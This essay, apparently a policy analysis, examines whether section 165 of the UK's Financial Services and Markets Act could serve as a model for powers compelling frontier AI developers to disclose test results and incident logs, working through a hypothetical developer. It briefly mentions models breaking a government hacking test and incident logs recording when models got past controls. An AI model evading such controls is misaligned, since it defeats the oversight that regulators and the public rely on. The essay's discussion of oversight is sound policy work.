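# Section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act as a model for compelling disclosures from AI developers

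## The power and the problem it might solve

Section 165 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (FSMA), the main statute on financial regulation in the United Kingdom, lets two public bodies demand information and documents by written notice. A bank that receives a notice must hand over what it describes by the date it sets, and the regulator does not need a court's permission to send one. No UK body has a comparable power over the safety of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The companies that train these models, usually called frontier AI developers, largely decide what to tell the British government about a new one. Two parliamentary committees want new law on AI. Drafters could copy section 165, but the difficulty is that it was developed for an industry where every firm needs a licence.

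### The regulators and the licence

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat their customers and works to keep markets honest. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks whether banks, insurers and the largest investment firms are financially sound enough to meet their obligations. Both regulate large banks. The FCA might ask a bank how it sold a batch of mortgages, while the PRA might ask whether the bank has enough capital to absorb the losses if borrowers default.

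The split dates from 2013. FSMA originally gave the whole job to the Financial Services Authority, and HM Treasury's explanatory notes to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* describe that arrangement. Parliament divided the work after the financial crisis of 2007–08, which is why section 165 now refers to "either regulator".

The regulators' power over firms begins with authorisation. Under FSMA, nobody may carry on a regulated activity in the UK, such as taking deposits, writing insurance or managing other people's investments, without authorisation or an exemption. Breaching this ban is a crime. A firm that wants permission must apply, show that it meets minimum standards, and accept the regulators' rules as a condition of doing business. The regulators can later narrow or withdraw the permission. Anyone who holds it is an "authorised person", a term that covers companies as well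 as individuals.

Section 165 relies heavily on authorisation. By the time the regulator sends a notice, it already knows who the firm is, who runs it and how to contact it, and the firm has a strong reason to keep the regulator content. A frontier AI developer, however, does not apply to any UK regulator before it trains a model or sells access to one.

### What section 165 provides

The section, under the heading *Regulators' power to require information*, has eleven subsections:

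1. Either regulator may, by written notice, require an authorised person to provide specified information or produce specified documents.
2. The recipient must comply within the reasonable period, and at the place, that the notice sets.
3. An officer with the regulator's written authorisation may demand the same kinds of material "without delay".
4. The power covers only material reasonably required in connection with the regulators' functions under the Act.
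5. The regulator may choose the form in which it receives information, within reason.
6. The regulator may require the recipient to verify information or authenticate documents.
7. The power extends to some people who hold no authorisation, chiefly those with a connection to an authorised person.
8. "Authorised person" includes someone who used to be one.
9. "Officer" includes the regulator's staff and agents.
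10. "Specified" means specified in the notice or, for an officer's demand, in the officer's written authorisation.
11. A connected person is, among others, a member of the authorised person's group or someone who controls it.

A notice to a mortgage lender might ask for every complaint about one product since January, plus the minutes of any board meeting that discussed it, as a spreadsheet and a set of files, within two weeks. The main limit on the power is subsection 4, which requires the regulator to be able to connect the request to a job that Parliament has given it.

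The FCA sometimes asks for information before compelling disclosure. In the part of its Handbook on recognised investment exchanges, which run organised markets, it undertakes to seek information through an "open, cooperative and constructive" relationship and to use a formal notice where that will not get the necessary results. The passage covers only exchanges, but it shows how a regulator can routinely rely on voluntary disclosure while keeping a compulsory power in reserve.

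Section 165 is also the mildest of the powers in Part XI of FSMA, which HM Treasury summarises as ranging from demands for information to entering premises with a warrant. Under section 166, a regulator can require a report from an independent expert, known as a skilled person. Sections 167 to 173 cover appointed investigators, who look into a firm's business generally or pursue particular suspicions such as insider dealing, and who can make people attend interviews and answer questions. Under section 176, a magistrate can issue a warrant for police to enter premises and take documents, for instance where somebody has failed to comply with an earlier demand. Both the regulator and the firm therefore know that ignoring a section 165 demand may lead to police entering the firm's premises. An AI statute that copied section 165 alone would lack these stronger powers.

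### Testing by agreement

AI's nearest equivalent to a supervisor is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023 that has more than 100 technical specialists. It tests models with their developers' permission. The arrangement produces results. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports AISI's finding that two OpenAI models had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

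In the same statement, Narayan described several weeks of work with the labs and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. A legal right to see those models would have put the British government in a stronger position, though a right in British law might not have settled matters with Washington. MPs on the Commons science committee had already raised concerns about access in 2024, according to Computer Weekly, citing reports that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, even though the companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

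Ministers have been promising a law for more than two years. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned legislation, repeated the intention in weaker terms. No frontier AI bill followed. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were holding it back to stay in step with the Trump administration, and by that summer a broader bill was being discussed for some later date. In a letter of 23 September 2026 to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Narayan committed only to "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The current legislative route is a cyber security bill, to which ministers have proposed adding a clause that would extend to AI companies abroad,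 as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

### Ten gaps

Pressure for firmer measures grew through the autumn. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, called for a new oversight body with enforcement powers covering the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a more detailed case in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November.

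Byrne's committee praises AISI and wants to protect it, but is concerned that AISI, which is not a regulator, relies on voluntary cooperation. That cannot guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that developers will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when public and company safety assessments disagree. The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's framework and makes recommendations on each. The second is the lack of statutory powers for model access. Several others also concern what the state can know. Nobody has to verify developers' safety claims independently, and developers do not have to produce safety evidence before release or report incidents.

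A section 165 for AI would fill only some of the ten gaps. It could get a regulator the incident log and the safety evidence, but it would not by itself stop a release, which is another of the gaps. Section 165 covers information and documents, whereas "model access" usually means letting outside experts run their own tests on the system. A regulator could therefore have every internal report on a model without having tested it.

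Besides disclosure, the committee wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, an international convention and targeted rules for known risks. It also concedes that firms based in the United States and China build most of the advanced models, outside the UK's jurisdiction, which is a problem for every British proposal in this area.

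On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved some way towards the committee when he gave MPs four principles for AI (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). One is transparency, under which developers would share what they know about risks and report incidents rapidly. Another is independent verification by experts who might work inside the labs. Burnham offered the principles as the start of an international conversation ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and did not announce a domestic statute.

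### The case against a British law

Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained on the BBC why he does not want one. He was answering, among others, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, who had just called for developers to open their models to independent researchers before commercial release. Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear, as Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

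He argues that the leading developers, which are in the United States and China and are racing each other, could keep their newest models out of Britain if it alone imposed a legal duty they disliked. British companies and public services would then lose tools that they increasingly rent from abroad, at a time when they need capable models to defend themselves against other people's. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) emphasises this need for defence. Reynolds added, in Constantin's account, that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. Officials also have a narrower fear, that AISI could lose the early access it already has if a new regulator is created.

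Reynolds was talking about compulsory testing and laws meant to slow frontier AI development, and an information notice is milder than either. It need not delay a release unless the regulator has a further power to act on what it learns, and a developer that already writes up its safety tests would spend little on sending them. Leaving a rich market to avoid that expense seems a strange choice.

The officials' fear is harder to dismiss because it applies however mild the law is. Companies now show AISI things that no statute requires them to. Once a statute exists, their lawyers may advise them to hand over only what it requires. The FCA's practice with exchanges suggests that cooperation can continue alongside compulsion, but American AI companies can more or less operate in Britain on their own terms, which exchanges cannot do.

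Evidence from the EU on whether developers would withdraw is mixed. In 2024 Meta declined to release a multimodal model there, blaming unpredictable regulation. Yet since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request, and the large American developers have continued to sell there. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so its bargaining position is weaker. Byrne is right that Parliament can still legally set terms for AI sold in Britain, but whether developers would accept them is a commercial decision that probably depends on how demanding the terms are.

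### Supervising AI developers like banks

No published proposal seems to use section 165 itself as the template for AI. People have instead proposed supervision in general, with finance as one of the models.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made an influential early version of the case. It argued for safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and ways of enforcing compliance, which might include a licensing regime and a supervisory authority with enforcement powers. Peter Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) goes into more detail, arguing for a supervisor that can gather information from developers and use its own judgement about how to act on it.

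Banks know far more about their own condition than outsiders do, much of the damage from their failure falls on other people, and their business changes too fast for a fixed rulebook. Regulators responded by questioning them continually. Frontier AI shares all three features, which makes the banking model attractive. But banks answer those questions as licensed firms, so a proposal to question AI developers without licensing them needs another way to compel answers. Metreweli, according to Business Quarter, drew her comparison from aviation and pharmaceuticals, where safety is assessed before a product reaches the public.

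### Developer D

Developer D is a hypothetical American company that trains frontier models. It has a UK subsidiary and sells access to its models to several British banks and an insurer. It plans to release a new model in three weeks.

Before then, a UK AI regulator, also invented, wants D's dangerous-capability test results, its log of safety incidents, and a description of the safeguards around the new model. The tests are D's own measurements of whether the model could, for example, help somebody break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The log records when D's models caused harm or got past a control.

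AISI could currently ask for all of this, but D could choose which parts to provide. D might let AISI test the model, as other developers do, but withhold the incident log because it is embarrassing. Their correspondence could easily take three weeks. The banks and the insurer that buy from D are authorised persons, so the FCA or the PRA could send them a section 165 notice now if it had a proper reason. D and its subsidiary are not authorised, because selling access to an AI model is not a regulated activity, even when the buyer is a bank.

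## Who can be asked: authorised and connected persons

The FCA or the PRA could probably send Developer D a section 165 notice now, even though D has no financial licence. Subsection 7 extends the power to several kinds of unlicensed person, including anyone who supplies a service to an insurer, and one of D's customers is an insurer. D's sales to banks do not bring it within the power. Whether a financial regulator can question an AI company therefore depends on the company's customers and shareholdings, and hardly at all on what its models can do.

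### Authorised persons, past and present

Most notices go to authorised persons, but subsection 8 also covers anyone who held a licence "at any time". If a firm gave poor pension advice in 2016 and surrendered its licence in 2019, the FCA can still demand the client files. Without subsection 8, a firm could avoid such demands by handing back its licence, which a firm in trouble may want to do anyway.

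### Connected persons

Either regulator can also send a notice to a connected person. Subsection 11 lists the authorised person's controllers, members of its group, its fellow partners, and people who hold one of the positions in Part I of Schedule 15. In 2022 the Treasury added people who help run the trusts behind funeral plans.

FSMA defines "group" and "controller" in *Part XXIX Interpretation*. A firm's group includes its parent companies, its subsidiaries, its parents' other subsidiaries and any other parent of its own subsidiaries. It also includes companies in which any of these has a "participating interest", a long-term shareholding that gives control or influence. Under the Act, a stake of 20% or more counts as a participating interest unless somebody shows otherwise.

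A controller is a person with at least 10% of the shares or votes in the firm or its parent. A smaller holding is enough if it gives significant influence over the firm's management, and shareholders who act in concert have to add their holdings together.

Suppose Alder Holdings owns all of Alder Bank, the only licensed company in the group, and all of Alder Software, which writes the bank's systems. Alder Bank owns 25% of Birch, a start-up that scores loan applications. Cedar, a pension fund, owns 12% of Alder Holdings.

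| Company | Tie to Alder Bank | Connected person? |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Holdings | Parent company | Yes, as a group member and a controller |
| Alder Software | Another subsidiary of the same parent | Yes, as a group member |
| Birch | The bank has 25% of its shares | Yes, unless the stake gives the bank no influence |
| Cedar | Has 12% of the bank's parent | Yes, as a controller |
| Another company in which Cedar invests | None, except a shared investor | No |

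A person can be asked for information even after the connection has ended, because subsection 11 covers anyone who "is or has at any relevant time been" in one of these positions. If Alder Holdings sold Alder Software in 2024, the regulator could still ask the software company about a failure of the bank's systems in 2023. Neither section 165 nor the Act's list of general definitions defines "relevant time", but it most naturally means the period the request concerns. On that reading, a company that left the group in 2010 would have a good objection to a request about 2025.

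Section 165 reaches individuals through Schedule 15 to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. Where the authorised person is a company, Part I of the schedule covers its current and former officers, managers, employees and agents, and its parent's current and former officers, managers and agents. The parent's ordinary employees are not covered, but "manager" is defined widely enough to include an employee who reports directly to a director or the chief executive and is responsible for keeping the company's records. The *connected person* entry in the FCA's Handbook glossary gives a plain version of the whole list. Bankers, auditors and solicitors appear only in Part II, which applies when the regulators have appointed investigators, so a section 165 notice cannot go to a firm's auditor merely because it is the auditor.

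FSMA defines a "body corporate" to include one formed under the law of another country, so a parent company incorporated in Delaware is a member of the group just as a UK parent would be.

### Exchanges, funds and suppliers

Subsection 7 lists recognised investment exchanges separately because they operate under a recognition order instead of an ordinary licence. The FCA can send a notice to an exchange or to anyone connected to it, using the same definition of connection. It can also question the operators of certain overseas investment funds, and the trustees and depositaries that hold or safeguard those funds' assets.

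Almost everyone on the original list had a formal place in the financial system or a corporate or personal tie to someone who did. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as Parliament first passed it, did not list suppliers. Two paragraphs added them later, and these matter more to AI companies than anything else in the subsection.

Paragraph (e), which dates from January 2016, lets either regulator question a person who provides "any service" to an insurer or reinsurer. Paragraph (da), in force since July 2021, lets the FCA question anyone who provides, or used to provide, a service to an "FCA investment firm" or certain of its parent companies. Part 9C of the Act defines such a firm, with some exceptions, as a licensed investment firm that has its registered or head office in the UK and that the PRA has not designated for its own supervision. Many brokers and portfolio managers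 qualify.

### If D sold only to a bank

Suppose that a high-street bank were D's only British customer. D would have no licence, and neither company would own shares in the other. Nor would D be the bank's agent, because an agent in law is a person with authority to act on someone else's behalf, which a software supplier does not normally have. Software marketed as an "agent" does not count either, because it is not a person. Subsection 7 does not list suppliers to banks, so neither regulator could send D a section 165 notice.

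A regulator could send a section 165 request to a bank that uses a model made by D, an AI developer. The bank would probably have its contract with D, any documentation D gave it, its own tests of the model and its correspondence about outages. It would be unlikely to have D's incident log or the unpublished results of D's dangerous-capability tests. The request would also have to serve the regulator's functions. A question about how the bank checked the model before using it on mortgage applications would easily meet that requirement, but a question about whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon would not obviously concern the supervision of a bank.

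There is an indirect route to D. Under section 166(7), which *Regulators power to require information* also includes, anyone who supplies a firm with services related to the subject of a skilled person report must give the expert whatever help the expert reasonably requires, and the regulator can ask a court for an injunction to enforce this. If the PRA commissioned a report on the bank's use of AI, D might have to explain to the expert how its model worked, although the subject of the report would still be the bank. Section 165A applies directly to suppliers of any authorised person, but only where the service, or its failure, would seriously threaten the stability of the financial system.

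But if D sold the same model to a ten-person brokerage that met the definition in Part 9C, the FCA could write to D straight away. This difference between a broker's suppliers and a bank's seems unlikely to be deliberate. The two supplier paragraphs came from separate reforms, one of insurance supervision under EU law and the other of the rules for investment firms, and no equivalent reform added a paragraph for banks' suppliers.

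### If D sells to an insurer

Paragraph (e) remains in force, but the Treasury's *Insurance and Reinsurance Undertakings (Prudential Requirements) (Amendment and Miscellaneous Provisions) Regulations 2024* (2024) narrowed it from 31 December 2024 by removing foreign insurers without a UK licence. An insurance undertaking now means a firm with permission under FSMA to carry on insurance business, or Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Overseas insurers with that permission still count. D's customer is a licensed British insurer, so the change does not affect D.

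The paragraph does not require the service to be important or related to insurance. Read literally, it would cover the company that runs the insurer's canteen. Access to an AI model is plainly a service, so the paragraph covers D.

This may be true of only one of the D companies. If the UK subsidiary signed the contract, it may be the only company that "provides" the service, while its American parent holds the test results. The rule on connected persons does not reach the parent, because it covers people connected to an authorised person or an exchange, not to a supplier. Section 165A, by contrast, expressly includes people connected to a supplier. The regulator could reply that the parent also provides the service, since its computers run the model, but D's lawyers could dispute this.

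They would have more to argue about if the insurer bought D's model through a cloud company, as many businesses do. The cloud company would then be the obvious service provider, and paragraph (e) does not mention subcontractors. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may not be providing a service to the insurer.

Suppose the regulators overcome these obstacles and send D a notice. The PRA might ask how the insurer would cope if D withdrew its model, and the FCA might ask for every incident in which the model mishandled a customer's claim. Both requests concern the insurer. It would be harder to justify asking for the rest of the incident log, which covers other customers in other industries, or for test results from a model that D has not yet released and the insurer does not use. The PRA could perhaps argue that the hacking tests matter to an insurer that sells cover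 against cyberattacks, since a more capable model might mean more claims. The argument is ingenious, but a regulator would not want to rely on it for access to safety information.

### If D's group includes a payments firm

If D bought a small British company that processes card payments, the purchase would not by itself put an "authorised person" in D's group, because such firms usually get their authorisation or registration under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), not under FSMA. But the regulations apply section 165 with "payment service provider" in place of "authorised person", and they keep the connected-person rule. As the firm's parent, D would therefore be a connected person, and so would D's other subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

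Ownership makes the difference here. A company that merely supplies technology to payments firms does not need to be authorised as a payments firm, because the FCA lists the services of "technical service providers" among the exclusions in its guidance.

Section 165 could plausibly reach an AI developer through a financial business in its group. Google trains frontier models and has had a UK subsidiary, Google Payment Limited, with FCA permission to issue electronic money. The notes to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* record that separate regulations on electronic money also apply Part XI of the Act, with modifications. This route would not reach an AI developer with no such business in its group, even if its models were more dangerous.

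The purchase would change whom the FCA could ask much more than what it could ask about. Its questions would have to serve its functions under the payments regulations. It could ask D about a model that the payments firm used to detect fraud, or about money moving between the firm and its parent, but it could not sensibly claim to need D's biological-weapon tests in order to supervise card payments. In the bank and insurer cases, the limit on whom the regulator can ask is easy to confuse with the limit on what it can ask about, because the regulator may have trouble reaching D at all. Here the FCA could send D a notice and still have no good reason to ask for the test results.

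### What an AI statute could copy

The connected-person rule would transfer well. AI developers, like banks, divide their business among several legal entities, and the UK entity may hold very little of the relevant information. If a statute covered only D's UK subsidiary, the subsidiary could truthfully reply that the safety team works in California and keeps its files there. A group rule would let the regulator question the parent as well, though serving and enforcing a notice abroad would still be difficult.

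Conversely, if the statute covered the American company, the group definition would bring in the subsidiary, which has staff and perhaps documents within easy reach of a British court.

Schedule 15 would be useful for much the same reason. At D, the person who keeps the incident log could well be a "manager" if she reports directly to a director. The schedule would also cover former employees, which matters because AI researchers change jobs often and sometimes leave over safety concerns. A regulator could ask a departed researcher for documents he still had, instead of waiting for him to volunteer them. If the statute started from the UK subsidiary, though, drafters would need to extend the schedule to all the parent's employees.

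A 10% threshold for controllers would need more thought, because it would take in large investors, and technology companies hold substantial stakes in some of the leading independent developers. An investor that also supplies the developer's computing might have useful records, but a pension fund with a similar stake would not. The threshold matters less than it seems, since the regulator would not have to send the pension fund a notice, but the companies affected would lobby about it.

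Part I of Schedule 15 also leaves out the outside organisations that developers pay to test their models, because they are not members of the developer's group or, usually, its agents. An AI regulator would want to reach these evaluators, since they may have written the frankest account of what a model can do. A provision adding them would be easy to draft, but developers might then hire fewer evaluators or show them less. Adding them would not be worth that risk if the regulator could get the same reports from the developer.

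Subsection 8, which extends the power to formerly authorised persons, could apply to AI developers almost unchanged. A developer that stopped selling in Britain would still have records of what its earlier models did there, and a regulator might want them most just after the developer left.

### Defining a covered developer

All of these extensions depend on FSMA's concept of an authorised person. No UK law defines an authorised AI developer, so a drafter who copied section 165 word for word would cover connected persons without identifying whom they must be connected with.

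An AI statute does not strictly need to license developers, but it does need a test for which companies it covers. It would have to define which company in a group counts as the developer, presumably the one that trains the model. It would also have to define what link with Britain is enough, and the obvious candidate is selling access to British customers. A test for size or risk would be harder to set.

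**Training compute** is the number of calculations that a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10^26. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use, so a compute test would have covered D long before this point, three weeks from its release. A regulator could check the figure with the cloud company that supplied the computers. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability, so a threshold that covers every leading model when Parliament passes the law may soon miss some. Ministers would need a power to change it by regulation.

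A **capability** test would depend on whether a model can do something dangerous, such as find and exploit unknown flaws in software. This is much closer to what the regulator cares about, but the regulator would need the developer's test results to know whether it had the power to demand them. A narrow preliminary power would solve this by letting the regulator ask any company that might qualify whether it does, with a penalty for a false answer. Even so, developers and officials would argue about which test to use and what score counts, and a developer could honestly conclude that its model fell just short.

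**Revenue** is easy to verify from audited accounts, and a revenue floor would exempt small companies. California reserves its heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. But revenue is the weakest of the tests on its own, because it measures commercial success. A floor would exclude a well-funded laboratory that had trained a powerful model and sold nothing, and might include a large company that had trained a modest one for its own use.

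Ministers could instead name the companies. Section 165C of FSMA is a precedent. It lets the Treasury make an order naming people, or kinds of people, whom the PRA may then question under section 165A. The Treasury must believe that their activities seriously threaten financial stability, or be acting on a recommendation from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Both Houses of Parliament normally have to approve the order first. In an emergency the Treasury can make it at once, but it lapses after 28 days, not counting longer parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approve it.

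Naming companies individually suits a small industry because everyone knows who is covered and nobody has to agree on a threshold. But ministers can only name companies they have heard of, and they may hesitate to name one whose cooperation they want. A list of mostly American companies would also look to the US government like targeting, even if the criteria were neutral.

The most workable version would probably require developers to notify the regulator that they exist once they reach a fairly low compute threshold, and include a power to name companies that the threshold misses. D would be covered on almost any test, because it has already trained frontier models and sells them here. A drafter should worry more about a company that trains its first frontier model next year, by an efficient method, with a few dozen staff and no customers.

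## Reaching firms that hold no licence

UK law already lets regulators question some companies that hold no financial licence. Parliament added a separate information power to FSMA in 2010 to deal with threats to financial stability. Ministers have also made regulations that apply section 165 to people it did not originally cover. Under a regime that took effect in 2025, the Treasury can name suppliers on which the financial sector depends, and the regulators can then oversee them. In October 2026 the government proposed powers over AI companies in a cyber security bill. Any of the four could serve as a pattern for an AI statute, but as they stand, none would get D's test results, incident log and safeguards to a regulator within three weeks.

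### Threats to financial stability

Section 165A took effect in June 2010, after a crisis in which some of the trouble had spread through funds and companies that the regulator of the day did not supervise. Only the PRA can use it. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the PRA can send a written notice to:

- anyone with a legal or beneficial interest in the assets of a "relevant investment fund";
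- anyone responsible for managing such a fund;
- anyone who provides a service to an authorised person;
- anyone whom the Treasury names or describes in an order;
- anyone connected with any of these people, on much the same definition of connection as in section 165.

A relevant investment fund is one whose assets include financial instruments traded in the UK or issued by a UK company. It can have a single investor. If a fund in New York owned shares in one company listed in London, the PRA could write to the fund's manager.

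The PRA may ask only for material that it considers is, or might be, relevant to the stability of some aspect of the UK financial system, or that the Bank of England reasonably needs for its own work on financial stability. The relevance condition is looser than the "reasonably required" limit in section 165, because it depends on the PRA's opinion and includes material that only might be relevant.

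Suppliers have a protection that fund managers lack. The PRA can demand information from a supplier, or from someone connected with it, only if it believes that UK financial stability is seriously threatened, or probably would be, by the service itself, by the way the supplier runs it or by an interruption to it. A contractor that cleans a bank's branches provides a service to an authorised person, but a failure to clean them would not endanger the financial system, so the PRA could not demand the contractor's records. A company that processed payments for several large banks would probably meet the test.

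Under section 165B, the PRA must send a written warning before issuing a notice, giving its reasons and allowing the recipient a reasonable period to object. It must then decide within a reasonable period whether to go ahead. If the PRA is satisfied that it needs the material without delay, it can skip the warning and the objections, but the notice must give reasons in either case. The PRA also could not use the power until it had written a policy on how it would do so, obtained the Treasury's approval and published it.

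Section 165 does not require the regulator to warn a bank before sending it a notice, or to give reasons. This difference from section 165B is easy to justify, because a bank accepts continuing supervision when it takes a licence, and a software company that happens to sell to a bank does not. AI developers are in the software company's position, so section 165B would be a reasonable starting point for a drafter who wanted to reduce their objections.

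The warning would delay disclosure. Suppose the PRA warned D on the first day of the three weeks and gave it seven days to object. If the PRA took two days to decide and then allowed seven more for compliance, D would deliver its documents around day 17, leaving four days to read them before the release. The urgent exception would save the first nine or ten days. But most frontier releases would look urgent to a regulator that learned of them three weeks ahead. If the exception applied to every release, developers would never get the warning.

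#### Could the PRA use it on D?

Section 165A covers a bank's suppliers and their parent companies, so it could apply to D whether D supplies the banks directly or through a subsidiary. The threat test would be harder to meet. An outage would be a nuisance if the banks use D's model to draft letters to customers, but if several large banks use it to screen payments for fraud and could not replace it quickly, the PRA could reasonably conclude that an outage would threaten the financial system. The result would depend largely on facts about the banks that D might not know.

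The PRA might also argue that the service is a threat even when it works, since a model good enough to protect a bank's network may be good enough to help someone break into it. AISI's finding that two OpenAI models had broken its hardest hacking test makes this more plausible than it would have been in 2010. But the subsection is about the service D provides to authorised persons, and the danger here would come from D's other customers, so the PRA would be stretching the words.

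If it got past the threat test, the looser relevance condition would help. The hacking results and many of the security incidents might well bear on financial stability. The biological-weapon tests would need a much longer argument. A severe pandemic would certainly hurt the banks, but by that reasoning almost any danger would bear on financial stability.

#### Two details worth copying

Since 2017 the PRA has been able to collect information for the Bank of England. This arrangement suggests an answer to the officials who fear that AISI would lose its early access if Parliament created an AI regulator. The statute could let the regulator demand whatever AISI reasonably needs, while AISI continued to test models by agreement and issued no notices itself. Developers would know that the regulator's compulsory power backed AISI's requests, so their relationship with AISI would change somewhat,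 but less than if AISI became the enforcer.

An order that singles out particular people can count as a "hybrid" instrument, which allows the people it affects to petition the House of Lords against it. Section 165C removes that procedure for Treasury orders. It also provides that when an emergency order lapses because Parliament has not approved it, anything already done under the order stands, and the Treasury may make another. A minister who named one AI company in an emergency order could therefore keep the documents that the company had handed over before the order lapsed.

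### Applying section 165 by reference

Drafters often apply an existing information power to others instead of writing a new one, as the payments regulations do. The notes to FSMA, as it stood in September 2019, had 23 entries for other legislation that had amended, applied, modified or extended section 165 or the Part of the Act that contains it. The subjects ranged from covered bonds and mortgage lending to claims management companies and credit unions in Northern Ireland.

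Regulation 26 of one such set of regulations, which the legal database Better Regulation publishes, shows the technique at its most thorough. As Better Regulation's *Information gathering and investigations under Part 11 of the 2000 Act* sets it out, the whole of Part XI applies to a new group of firms, and the reader has to make a series of substitutions:

| Wording in Part XI | How to read it | Result |
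|---|---|---|
| The 2000 Act | This Part of the regulations | The FCA's questions must serve its job under the regulations |
| An authorised person | A designated firm | Firms on the new list can receive notices |
| Either regulator | The FCA only | The PRA has no role |
| Section 165(7)(b) to (e) | Omitted | Exchanges, overseas funds and insurers' suppliers drop out, but connected persons stay |

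The regulation appears to come from one of two sets that the Treasury made in 2015 to help small businesses borrow. One set makes large banks share credit data about those businesses with credit reference agencies. The other makes them give online finance platforms details of the applicants they turn down. The Treasury designates the firms under both sets.

The first substitution in the table has the largest effect. Under section 165(4), the material must relate to the regulator's functions under "this Act". The substitution replaces the Act with the new regulations, so the limit now refers to functions under those regulations. The FCA can therefore ask a designated firm how it is sharing credit data without having to show that the answer bears on the firm's capital or its treatment of consumers.

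A lighter version appears in Better Regulation's *Regulation 60 Information gathering*. It applies four sections of FSMA to the people covered by another regulation "as they apply" to an authorised person. The four are section 165, the power to require skilled person reports, some supplementary rules on documents and the provision on criminal offences. It leaves out appointed investigators and search warrants.

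According to the notes to FSMA, regulation 60 comes from the Brexit legislation. Before Brexit, European financial firms could serve British customers under a licence from their home country. Afterwards, some needed time to carry out contracts they had already signed. The government let them do so for a limited period without a UK licence, and during that period the regulators could question them as though they had one.

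These firms are the closest existing parallel to D. They were foreign, they served British customers without a UK licence, and they had to answer section 165 notices. But they needed the concession, because without it they risked committing a crime each time they performed a contract. D already sells here freely, and a statute that made answering notices a condition of selling in Britain would take that freedom away, so developers may resist it in a way that a German insurer winding down its British policies would not.

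#### A version for AI

Ministers would need a new Act to make such regulations for AI, because the powers they have used so far came from legislation on finance, small business and the EU. An AI Act could be short. Its central clause might provide that section 165 applies to a covered AI developer as it applies to an authorised person, that "either regulator" means the AI regulator, and that the regulator's functions are those in the AI Act.

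If its functions included assessing the risks of frontier models, D's regulator could then demand the hacking results, the biological-weapon results and the incident log in a single notice, without having to show that a bank depended on D.

Borrowing still has drawbacks. Anyone who wanted to know what D must do would have to read two Acts, and if Parliament amended section 165 to suit financial regulation, it could accidentally change AI companies' duties. The drafter would also have to remove provisions that have no meaning for an AI regulator, such as the one about the Bank of England's financial stability objective.

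The technique makes most sense when a regulator whose staff already use the power every day takes on one more type of firm. A new AI regulator would have no established practice to preserve. Section 165 has only eleven main subsections, so Parliament might as well write out an AI version in full. Courts could still look to decisions on section 165 where the wording matched.

### Critical third parties

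British banks rent much of their computing from a few technology companies. During an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025, customers of several banks, including Lloyds, had trouble using their accounts. The banks answer to the regulators for such failures, but no regulator had supervised the cloud companies as such.

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* added sections to FSMA, beginning with section 312L, that let regulators oversee suppliers that hold no licence. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party, which brings the services it provides to the financial sector under the direct oversight of the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England. The regulators' detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025.

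The Treasury may designate a company only if it thinks that failure or disruption of the company's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how much essential activities depend on those services, and how many firms and what types of firm use them. It must also consult the regulators and let the company make representations.

Section 312L sets a lower bar than section 165A, which requires the PRA to consider that a supplier poses a serious threat or would be likely to pose one. Under section 312L, it is enough that a failure could threaten stability, or confidence alone. The Treasury also makes this judgement only once, when it designates the company. The regulators can then send notices without assessing each time whether the company endangers the system.

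The regulators can demand information and documents from a designated company and from people connected with it, commission skilled person reports and appoint investigators. Many of these powers resemble those in Part XI. The rules also require the company, without being asked, to report serious incidents that affect its financial customers, assess its own compliance every year, and test whether it could keep its services going through a severe disruption.

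Under section 165 the regulator must know enough to ask for an incident log, and it may not learn that an incident has happened until long afterwards. A reporting duty requires the company to tell the regulator without being asked. An AI statute would need both the power and the duty, because a regulator that receives a brief incident report will usually want the documents behind it.

#### Designating an AI developer

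A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated anybody. In its January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate the AI and cloud providers most important to the sector by the end of the year. The big cloud companies were the obvious candidates because so many banks rely heavily on them.

The test does not exclude AI developers, but showing enough dependence is difficult. D's handful of banks and one insurer would probably not be enough if they used the model for routine office work. The case would be far stronger if most of the large banks ran fraud checks or customer payments through the model and no rival could replace it within a day or two.

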